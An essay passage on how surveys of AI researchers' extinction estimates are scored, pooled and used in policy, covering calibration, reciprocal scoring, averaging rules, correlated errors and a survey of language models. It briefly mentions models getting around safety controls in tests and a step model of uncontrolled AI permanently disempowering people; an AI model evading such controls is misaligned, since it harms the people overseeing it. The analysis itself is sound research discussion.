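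The test could instead use yes-or-no events, but then the choice of score matters a great deal. Cooke's reply to Clemen shows this with two imaginary weather forecasters who give chances of rain between 5% and 95% for 1,000 days. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5% of the days with a 5% forecast, 15% of the days with a 15% forecast, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days with a forecast below 50% and always rains on the others. A calibration score ranks the first forecaster higher, but the Brier score ranks the second higher because their forecasts perfectly separate wet days from dry ones.

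The second forecaster is better for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. But to interpret a researcher's 5%, we need to know whether events the researcher calls 5% likely happen about one time in twenty or, as with the second forecaster, never. Finding out would take dozens of test events for each researcher, as with the rocket launches.

### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring doesn't require a known answer. Organisers divide forecasters with good track records into two groups and pay each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and aim for the truth should do the same, because their best estimate of the truth is then also their best prediction of that group's median.

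In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the idea on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, each with five $100 prizes. The table gives each group's median error relative to the unscored group's average (lower is better).

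| How the group could win | Error of best guesses | Error over the whole range of percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Coming closest to the real outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Coming closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who had to predict the superforecasters' forecasts did almost as well as those who had to predict the outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no reason to be accurate. The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant only across the whole range of percentiles.

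This is a good result for short-run questions. The 17 superforecasters whose answers served as the standard were competing to predict the real outcomes, so anyone trying to match them had an indirect incentive to be accurate. A survey about extinction would lack that incentive, because both groups could be paid only for agreeing with each other.

Karger and colleagues describe how that can go wrong. They imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they all give the same answer, none of them gains by changing it alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do the careful work, they have to do it too, provided they expect it to lead everyone to the same answer.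 The tournament's participants gave very different answers on extinction from AI after months of careful work.

The method also rewards people for copying the other group's biases and for ignoring what only they know. Karger and colleagues' remedy for private information is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody does is 0.5%, so it's worth taking the article into account. Large teams wouldn't help with a test result that a company keeps to itself. An employee who had seen an alarming result would earn more by forecasting as if they hadn't.

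Reciprocal scoring has an even simpler problem with AI researchers, because the expected answer is already well known. Someone paid to predict what other AI researchers will say about extinction can look up the AI Impacts survey and answer 5%. The scoring would then mostly measure how well people know the field's opinion. The organisers would get the same number back with much less disagreement, which could easily be mistaken for growing confidence. Reciprocal scoring may still be useful for questions without a well-known answer, such as which safety rule would reduce the risk most, if enough of the forecasters do serious work.

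### What an AI survey would need to add

AI Impacts couldn't put thousands of researchers through a two-day workshop, but it could invite a few hundred randomly chosen respondents to a longer, paid session. They would practise giving percentiles and then answer at least ten test questions whose correct answers would be known within a year. Live video calls would probably be better than another online form. Colson and Cooke note that experts did worse in a set of panels that the World Health Organization ran remotely, but are not sure that distance was the reason.

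The test questions should cover more than the speed of progress. Experts could also predict how many serious AI accidents the authorities will record, how often a new model will get around its safety controls in a specified test, or how many countries will pass a certain kind of law. These measures are closer to the causes of a catastrophe than a model's mathematics score, and less likely to all rise together. An anonymous code could link each expert's test answers to their extinction estimate while preserving the privacy that makes frank answers possible.

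Ten questions would be enough to identify people as overconfident as David, but not to rank the rest. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the tournament that produced the first superforecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Researchers could reach that number by surveying the same people over several years, which would also show whether good scores one year predict good scores the next.

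Even then, the organisers shouldn't use the weights to produce a new headline probability of extinction. They could instead publish the extinction estimates of the well-calibrated and badly calibrated respondents side by side. If the two groups gave similar answers, critics could no longer blame the 5% on researchers who are bad at judging uncertainty in their own field. If the well-calibrated group's median were 1% or 15%, that would be some reason to move towards that figure. The strength of that reason would depend on how far skill at predicting next year's accidents carries over to predicting whether humans will lose control.

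## Turning thousands of answers into one number

The fifth premise is that the summary number preserves whatever knowledge the individual answers contain. Each rule for combining the answers depends on assumptions about where they came from and what the result is for, and people who quote a single figure rarely mention those assumptions.

### Four ways to combine five answers

Suppose five researchers put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 17.2%.

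The geometric mean of odds compares answers by ratio instead of by difference. This method converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of the n odds, and converts the result back into a probability. Here the odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is 0.0457, which is a probability of about 4.4%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so some people call this "averaging log odds".

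Extremising pushes a pooled forecast further from 50%, on the theory that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 2.5, odds of 0.0457 become 0.00045, a probability of about 0.045%.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | Highest answer 90% instead of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
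| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 17.2% | 17.2% | 23.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Extremised, exponent 2.5 | 0.045% | 0.0014% | 0.11% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answers, so it barely changes if sceptics answer one in a million instead of one in a thousand. If a fifth of respondents made that change, the geometric mean would fall to about a quarter of its previous value.

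On the general question, the survey's mean of 16.2% is more than three times its median of 5% because a minority of very high answers raises the mean. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The highest twentieth of answers were therefore 70% or more, and they account for at least 3.5 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points.

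At the other end, at least about one respondent in twenty answered 0% or something that rounds to it. A single zero would make the geometric mean of odds zero, but someone also answered 100%, which corresponds to infinite odds, so the mean is undefined until an analyst chooses values to replace the zeros and hundreds. If exactly one in twenty answered zero, counting those answers as 0.0001% instead of 0.1% would lower the pooled odds by about 30%. People who type 0% may mean some tiny fraction, which wouldn't affect the median but would matter a lot for the geometric mean.

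### Which rule suits which purpose

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the right rule for combining opinions depends on what the combined opinion is for. It may need to represent everybody fairly, or to get as close to the truth as the group's evidence allows. They think the arithmetic mean can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way to get at the truth, even if better experts get more weight.

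The median is the natural choice for describing typical opinion, because a few joke or extreme answers can't move it far. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it, so it's a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

The arithmetic mean is better for estimating expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose you think one of the five researchers is right and have no idea which. There is a one in five chance that the risk is 60%, a one in five chance that it is 20%, and so on, which makes the overall chance of catastrophe 17.2%. About 70% of the expected loss comes from the possibility that the most worried researcher is right. That share is appropriate if the most worried researcher is as likely to be right as the others. If some of the high answers are careless, or mean "no idea", those errors affect the mean and any decision based on it.

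Arithmetic means also add up to 100% across a list of outcomes when each person's answers do. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while the arithmetic mean gives each a third. The survey's means for the five long-run outcomes also add up to 100%.

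Grace and colleagues combine answers differently for different questions. For extinction, they report the median and mean of the raw answers. For the date when machines will outperform people at every task, they fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then average the curves. The average probability reaches 50% in 2047, which may not be the median researcher's date. Their 10% chance by 2027 would be the same whether every respondent gave 10% or one in ten was certain and the rest thought it impossible.

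A strong argument for using the geometric mean of odds to pool evidence is that it gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after pooling their answers, as a pooling method should. Suppose the five researchers all learn of a laboratory accident that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. With the geometric mean of odds, the result is 31% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 42% and pooling first gives 68%. *Support for geometric pooling* finds that geometric pooling keeps an advantage of this kind even if the experts started from different opinions.

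Sometimes the pooled answer should lie outside the range of the individual answers. If two experts both start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, someone who has both pieces of evidence should say 10%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that an arithmetic mean with fixed weights is under-confident in such situations. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities when experts hold private information and taking the geometric mean when they share the same information.

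Extremising is meant to correct for this without knowing what evidence anybody holds, but it needs a starting point. If the two experts had started at 10% and each found evidence that raised their estimate to 25%, the combined answer should be 50%, even though their final estimates are the same as before. The usual formula assumes a starting point of 50%, and it lowers the five researchers' pooled 4.4% to 0.045%. If they had started at 1%, the same exponent would raise it to 31%. Nobody knows where AI researchers started, or whether they share a starting point, so the result of extremising their answers would mostly depend on the starting point assumed.

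### What tests and theorems can settle

The geometric mean of odds does slightly better than the simpler rules on questions with known answers. Ville Satopää and colleagues found this in 2014 with 69 geopolitical questions, and extremising improved accuracy further. A later comparison used 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and gave recent forecasts more weight. Measured by Brier score, where lower is better, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. Extremising away from 36%, the share of the questions that turned out "yes", lowered the geometric mean's score to 0.106, although nobody could have known that share in advance. Without the extra weight for recent forecasts, the geometric mean scored 0.130, so the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of average.

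These are good reasons to use the geometric mean for forecasters who follow the news and see how their forecasts turn out. They apply much less to one-off answers, some of them exactly zero, from people who may never have thought about the question.

In the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one reader suggested why the geometric mean does well. He described a simulation in which experts watch the same evidence unfold but stop at different, unknown times. Those with extreme forecasts have usually watched longer, so a rule that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better. Another reader gave an example where the arithmetic mean fails. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person says one in ten, the average is about one in 100, which makes buying tickets look like a bargain.

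But sometimes the tenth person is right. Suppose ten people estimate your chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine see a long string of letters and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus and says one in ten. The numbers are the same as in the lottery example, so no formula that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

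A card game makes the difficulty even clearer. Players A, B and C each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards and both put the chance that C wins at 50%. Either of them would have said 0% if they held the king, so C must have it and is certain to win. But the median, both means and the usual form of extremising all combine their answers into 50%.

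Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, show that no useful guarantee holds for every possible arrangement of evidence. They do get one if experts' information overlaps so that each extra expert adds less than the one before, a condition that rules out the card game. Their method also extremises, but away from a known baseline, with a factor of about 1.7 for large groups. *Robust forecast aggregation* is more discouraging about large groups. It shows that if the aggregator doesn't know how the experts' evidence relates to the truth, no rule is guaranteed to beat a flat forecast of 50%, even if their evidence is independent and equally good.

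### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice of average matters most when answers differ by factors of thousands or millions, as estimates of AI extinction often do. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, argued that people who ignore such uncertainty exaggerate the danger. The essay drew on a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents estimated the probability of each of six steps towards an out-of-control AI causing a catastrophe, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The steps came from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

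| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
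| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. The author then simulated 5,000 possible worlds, choosing one respondent's answer at random for each step. Low answers had a large effect because high ones can't offset them when the steps are multiplied. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, even if the sixth is 100%. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulated worlds. The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, the geometric mean of odds across all the worlds.

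Critics objected that this is the wrong probability to bet on. If the risk in your world is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, a catastrophe has a 25% chance of happening, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Someone who trusted the 9% would turn down a bet that wins $80 if the catastrophe happens and loses $20 otherwise, although the bet gains $5 on average. The essay's own results show the same problem. About 5% of its simulated worlds had a risk of at least 50%, so those worlds alone contribute at least about 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%.

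The arithmetic mean of the simulated risks was about 9.7%. Because the simulation chose each step's answer independently, it must also roughly equal the product of the six arithmetic means. The 18.7% was higher because the table's "averages" are geometric means of odds, which were higher than the arithmetic means for these steps. So the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes largely from switching kinds of average, first at each step and then across the worlds. Uncertainty about the steps doesn't by itself lower the probability of a catastrophe.

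The method came from an earlier paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. The distinction between an average and a probability matters there because the expected *number* of civilisations can be enormous while the chance that any exist is small. But a risk of catastrophe is already a probability, and averaging it over possible worlds gives another probability.

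Choosing each step's answer separately also produces combinations that no respondent gave. If a pessimist gives each of two steps 90% and an optimist gives each 10%, their own overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers adds two combinations at 9% each and lowers the average to 25%. Critics also pointed out that a model in which six things must all go wrong tends to produce low numbers, while a model with many separate routes to disaster would tend to produce high ones.

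The author conceded that there was a case for the arithmetic mean but argued that the spread mattered more than any average. Suppose houses in an area have an average yearly fire risk of 10% because some electricians did terrible work. Your own house's risk may be 1% or 50%, so it makes sense to find out who wired it before paying for very expensive insurance. This is a good argument for investigating which kind of world we live in, and it doesn't depend on the 1.6%. The author still took a 1.6% risk seriously, comparing it to being asked to donate bone marrow to a stranger at a 1.6% risk of death, which he would have to think about very hard.

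### How many independent opinions there are

Whichever average you choose, it can only remove errors that differ from person to person. Suppose every researcher's error has the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and ρ is the correlation between any two researchers' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With n researchers, the variance of the arithmetic mean is

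σ² / n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If their errors were unrelated, it would be σ² / n. The correlated group is therefore worth only as much as a smaller group of independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 100 respondents are worth | 1,321 respondents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,321 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 93 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

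With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,321 people who answered the general question count as about five independent respondents. Inviting a million more would not help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

Nobody can measure ρ for extinction, because the true risk is unknown. The spread of answers doesn't reveal it, since the answers would be just as scattered if everyone's estimate were ten percentage points too high as if they were right on average. But if ρ were 0.2, the standard deviation of 23 percentage points in answers to the general question would imply a shared error of typically 11 or 12 points. An error of that size is plausible when researchers are judging an event that has never happened. By comparison, the usual calculation, which treats respondents as independent, puts the uncertainty in the mean at about 0.6 points.

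There is direct evidence that people who estimate AI risk draw on the same sources. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament received background material with seven earlier forecasts and survey results on AI risk. Four of these were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' median estimate before any discussion was 6%. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others saw the well-known estimates of about 10% as the most alarmist opinion available and didn't want to go higher. Another estimated that about an eighth of his group had reused Carlsmith's model with their own numbers.

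The list can't fully explain the answers, because the superforecasters had the same material and ended with a median of 0.38%. It may still have narrowed the range of answers that people considered respectable. The sources on the list also weren't necessarily independent of one another. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* searched for models that broke the danger into steps with probabilities and found eleven, which were Carlsmith's and ten reviews that filled in his steps differently. The eleven estimates therefore come from one analysis with eleven sets of inputs.

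Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey were not shown such a list, but the 5% median from 2016 had been public for years, and news stories had repeated it after the 2022 round. Some of the answers behind the new 5% median may therefore have been influenced by the earlier figure.

### What 241 language models answered

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the general question word for word, five times at each available setting. The models had no web access. Their median answer was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of that among the researchers.

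Developers train language models on much of the same text, including the survey results and years of argument about them, so the 241 models can't be treated as independent experts. Doing so would give their mean a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, which would overstate its precision. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk concludes that the 10% is "unlikely to be an independent judgment" and is more plausibly an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models to behave.

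Two of his findings are harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% for one at the expensive end. Models also gave higher upper limits for the risk when they reasoned for longer, although their best estimates barely changed. Perhaps capable models' estimates reflect something about their own abilities, or perhaps these models learned from different writing or were trained differently. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training data.

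Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among later ones. Among people working separately, growing agreement might mean that the evidence was getting clearer. Among models, it could equally mean that developers' training data and methods are becoming more alike. A journalist who reports the 10% as confirmation of the researchers' worries may be counting the same opinions twice, because the models may have learned them from the researchers.

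### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Most averaging rules favor the majority's answer, even when a minority knows something the majority doesn't. To correct for this, the economist Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017 asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The best-known example of the "surprisingly popular" method is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65% say yes. Those people expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to say yes. If respondents predict, on average, that 75% will say yes, then "no" gets 35% of the answers instead of the expected 25%. This makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, which is also the correct one.

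The method could be useful for AI if a few researchers had seen alarming results that their colleagues hadn't. Those researchers would give a high probability of catastrophe and predict that most others would give a low one. A survey could ask whether the risk is at least 10% and what share of respondents will say yes.

Yet an answer's share might differ from predictions only because researchers don't know one another's opinions. In the tournament, the people most convinced of AI risk overestimated how worried others were. If AI researchers do the same, a worried answer will tend to be less popular than predicted, and the method will count against it even if the worried researchers have better evidence. As with reciprocal scoring, respondents could also look up the last survey to predict one another's answers.

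*Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) examines how much such predictions can help when the person combining the answers doesn't know how the experts' evidence relates to the truth. In the general case they don't help, because no rule has a better worst case than following the first expert. They can help in some cases where each expert's evidence is independent once the truth is given. AI researchers share many of their sources, so they are unlikely to meet that condition.

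## What policymakers can and cannot do with the numbers

Campaigners and lawmakers already use estimates of AI risk to argue for particular laws, some of them expensive. A government can use an uncertain estimate sensibly, but only if it knows which of its decisions depend on that estimate.

### Where the figures turn up

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of experts' warnings on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which 48% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, rather than the much larger 2023 survey, in which 38% did. According to a footnote, even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify immediately shutting down the whole field of AI.

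Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the newer 38%. They work at MIRI, where Soares is president. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. It would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation, restrict some AI research and put every large group of AI chips under inspection. They report the survey result accurately, including its condition that AI can outperform people at everything. But they also write that many experts see around a 10% chance of extinction, and that such a chance is "unacceptable". The survey question covered more than extinction, and most respondents gave a number below 10%.

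Correcting the figure wouldn't weaken their argument much. They point out that governments impose strict safety rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly, and that comparison would still hold at 5% or 1%. A more serious weakness is that nuclear engineers can estimate many of their risks from records of how often parts fail, and a reactor safety rule costs far less than halting AI progress worldwide.

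Members of Congress have also used individuals' estimates. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, would stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and energy costs. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes us out and don't mention the survey. The book's website quotes him in 2024 putting his own estimate above 50%, so legislators can choose which of his figures to cite. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

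The same 10–20% range came up at a Senate hearing. According to a Citizen Portal summary, a researcher testified that people who cite it are "not exaggerating it" and that the risk could be much higher if development continues without regulation. The summary has Hinton's first name wrong, so its other details may also be unreliable.

On 3 September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later. According to Common Dreams, Sanders responded to Coxon's warning by saying that the people building AI admit it could threaten humanity, and "that is why" he would soon introduce a ban. He had already announced the ban, so Coxon's warning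 can't have been the original reason for it. Politicians often use expert opinion to support a decision they have already made, and that doesn't make the decision wrong.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using them

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should set such figures aside. They don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts privately, but they hold governments to a higher standard because a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, the people who lose by this will ask why. If they are told that forecasters think there is a 5% chance of extinction, they will ask why the forecasters think so. Likewise, if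 two academics announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would prepare for it without seeing their evidence.

A forecaster could base an estimate on past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different comparison group might change the insurers' estimate by 20%. For AI extinction, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

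A well-tested theory could make up for the lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often much larger ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to destroy agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive start from guesses about how much computation a human brain does, but even a correct guess would not show whether people could control that AI.

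That leaves the forecaster's own record, but we wouldn't believe a prediction of an alien landing just because the forecaster was good at calling elections. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on statistical grounds, that you can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other reports it unless it is below 1%, in which case they report 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which is also common, it would take about a hundred million.

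Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they describe such a test as impossible. They assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck accounts for most of the difference in scores. If both answer the same questions, much of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either scoring rule, or about 1,000 if every event has a true probability below 1%. That is still an enormous test for one person, and passing it would show skill at judging rare events that people can observe, which may not carry over to extinction.

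They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe in AI's power are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low. They think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

They write that polling researchers and publishing the totals is "misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers". They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. They do see a use for forecasts of AI's abilities and its effects on jobs or military spending, because forecasters can build a track record on these questions.

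### Why ignoring the numbers doesn't remove the guess

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify 5% over 1%. But a government still has to choose a policy, and any choice, including doing nothing, amounts to a bet on the size of the risk. A minister who leaves AI alone because the probabilities are unreliable acts as if the risk were low enough to accept, just as one who bans it acts as if the risk were high enough to outweigh the drawbacks of a ban. Unless ministers give a number, the public can't see or dispute the guess behind the decision.

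Words such as "negligible" can mean very different probabilities to different people. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes asking members of a committee that advises the US Environmental Protection Agency to put probabilities on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that counted as "likely" differed between members by a factor of about ten thousand, and some probabilities counted as "likely" for one member and "not likely" for another. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use a number to make their position clear, and it is more informative than "negligible". They write that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call techno-optimist, which puts their own limit at roughly 0.015%.

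One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restrictions are unnecessary and would increase it. The reader would accept their test that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, but would add that it should also help if the risk is high. This is a good objection, and it removes most of the support that the essay's scepticism seems to give to leaving AI alone.

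Uncertainty doesn't justify a high number either. titotal imagines a friend called Ed who knows almost nothing about supervolcanoes. Someone asks Ed how likely Yellowstone is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and he answers 5% because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high. Some AI researchers may have answered 5% for the same reason.

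The demand for public justification is harder to answer. An average of unexplained guesses is a poor reason to give people for a law that takes something valuable from them. But the demand also applies to AI companies, which expose people without their consent to a danger that some of the companies' own staff take seriously. A survey can't settle whether the burden of proof belongs to those who want to build the technology or to those who want to stop them, because that is a political question. A government could base its public case mainly on evidence about AI systems, such as failed safety tests and recorded accidents, and cite the survey only to show that researchers haven't ruled out a catastrophe.

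### When asking experts is worth the trouble

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has questioned experts about climate change, forests and the cost of nuclear reactors. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he warns against using expert elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. He would use it only when a decision has to be made soon and the best available research doesn't provide enough knowledge to make it. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* likewise calls it one of the only options when policy can't wait for conclusive evidence.

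AI policy may well meet that condition. It is less clear that it meets another of Morgan's conditions, that somebody must have predictive expertise. In his slides, Morgan, much like Colson and Cooke, questions whether such expertise exists when the outcome depends on how people and societies behave.

Morgan also distinguishes elicitation from polling, which requires a sample that represents a population. For elicitation, he wants the full range of responsible opinion, so he looks for experts from every major school of thought. He generally prefers to show their answers side by side because a combined answer may not represent anybody's view, especially if the experts explain the subject in very different ways.

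By these standards, the AI Impacts survey is a poll, which changes how much its faults matter. An elicitation with a 15% response rate could be perfectly good if it included every important point of view, but one that recorded no reasons would be nearly useless to Morgan, who wants to know why experts disagree.

Morgan also challenges people's answers. In an imaginary conversation he uses as an example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss his flight, and raises his maximum to 65. An AI researcher who types 5% into an online form isn't asked a follow-up question like this. In real interviews, Morgan usually brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the research and can point out when an answer conflicts with a published result. Sometimes the expert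 had forgotten the result, but more often they know about it and explain why they distrust it. That explanation is more informative to a policymaker than the original number.

Government agencies already have rules for using expert judgement. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* allows quick methods as well as elaborate ones, but for all of them it requires organisers to define the question well, choose people with suitable expertise, review the evidence, guard against known biases and record the experts' reasons. The AI Impacts survey would not qualify as the basis for a food safety rule, because its respondents did not review any evidence together and mostly gave no reasons.

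### Separating evidence from ignorance

Even a careful interview may lose some of what an expert knows if it ends with a single probability. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* points out that standard methods assume such numbers can capture experts' knowledge, although work in decision theory has shown that this isn't necessarily true. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests an alternative for AI policy in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026).

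Lohn starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But your evidence for a star covers only one side, or 1/6 of the die. Only two sides are known to be blank, so as many as four, or 4/6, could have stars. He calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility. The gap between them is what you don't know, and it would disappear if you saw the hidden sides.

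An expert on AI risk can be described by three similar numbers that add up to 1: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, Plausibility is the first plus ignorance, and

probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against)

Two experts who both say 25% can therefore mean different things. One might assign 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and think research has little left to add. The other might assign 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, and think we know almost nothing. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell whether more research would help.

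Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration, in which the sceptics initially put the risk at about 0.1% and the concerned participants put it at 25%. Both sides could in principle rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe equally, at 0.0005 in his example. The sceptics would get 0.1% if they rated the evidence against it at 0.4995, and the concerned group would get 25% if they rated that evidence at 0.0015. The two sides would then be disagreeing about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is. Lohn doubts that this fully explains the gap, because they also found different arguments for danger convincing, but nobody asked the participants the questions that would settle it.

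Combining experts' answers is the difficult part of the method. If one expert says 15% and another, working independently, says 20%, the combined result depends on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

Suppose one expert assigns a weight of 0.15 to a catastrophe and another assigns 0.2. If the rest of each expert's weight represents ignorance, the chance that neither has informative evidence is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. The other 0.32 counts as evidence for a catastrophe, and there is no evidence against it. If the rest is instead evidence against a catastrophe, both experts point to catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03, and both point to safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert points to catastrophe and the other to safety. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the other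 two weights until they add up to 1.

| What the rest of each answer means | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The differences grow as more experts join. If ten independent experts all say 20%, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 89% when the remaining 80% represents ignorance, but about one in a million when it represents evidence against extinction. In the second case, the rule effectively starts from 50%, so each answer of 20% lowers the result further, as in the usual form of extremising.

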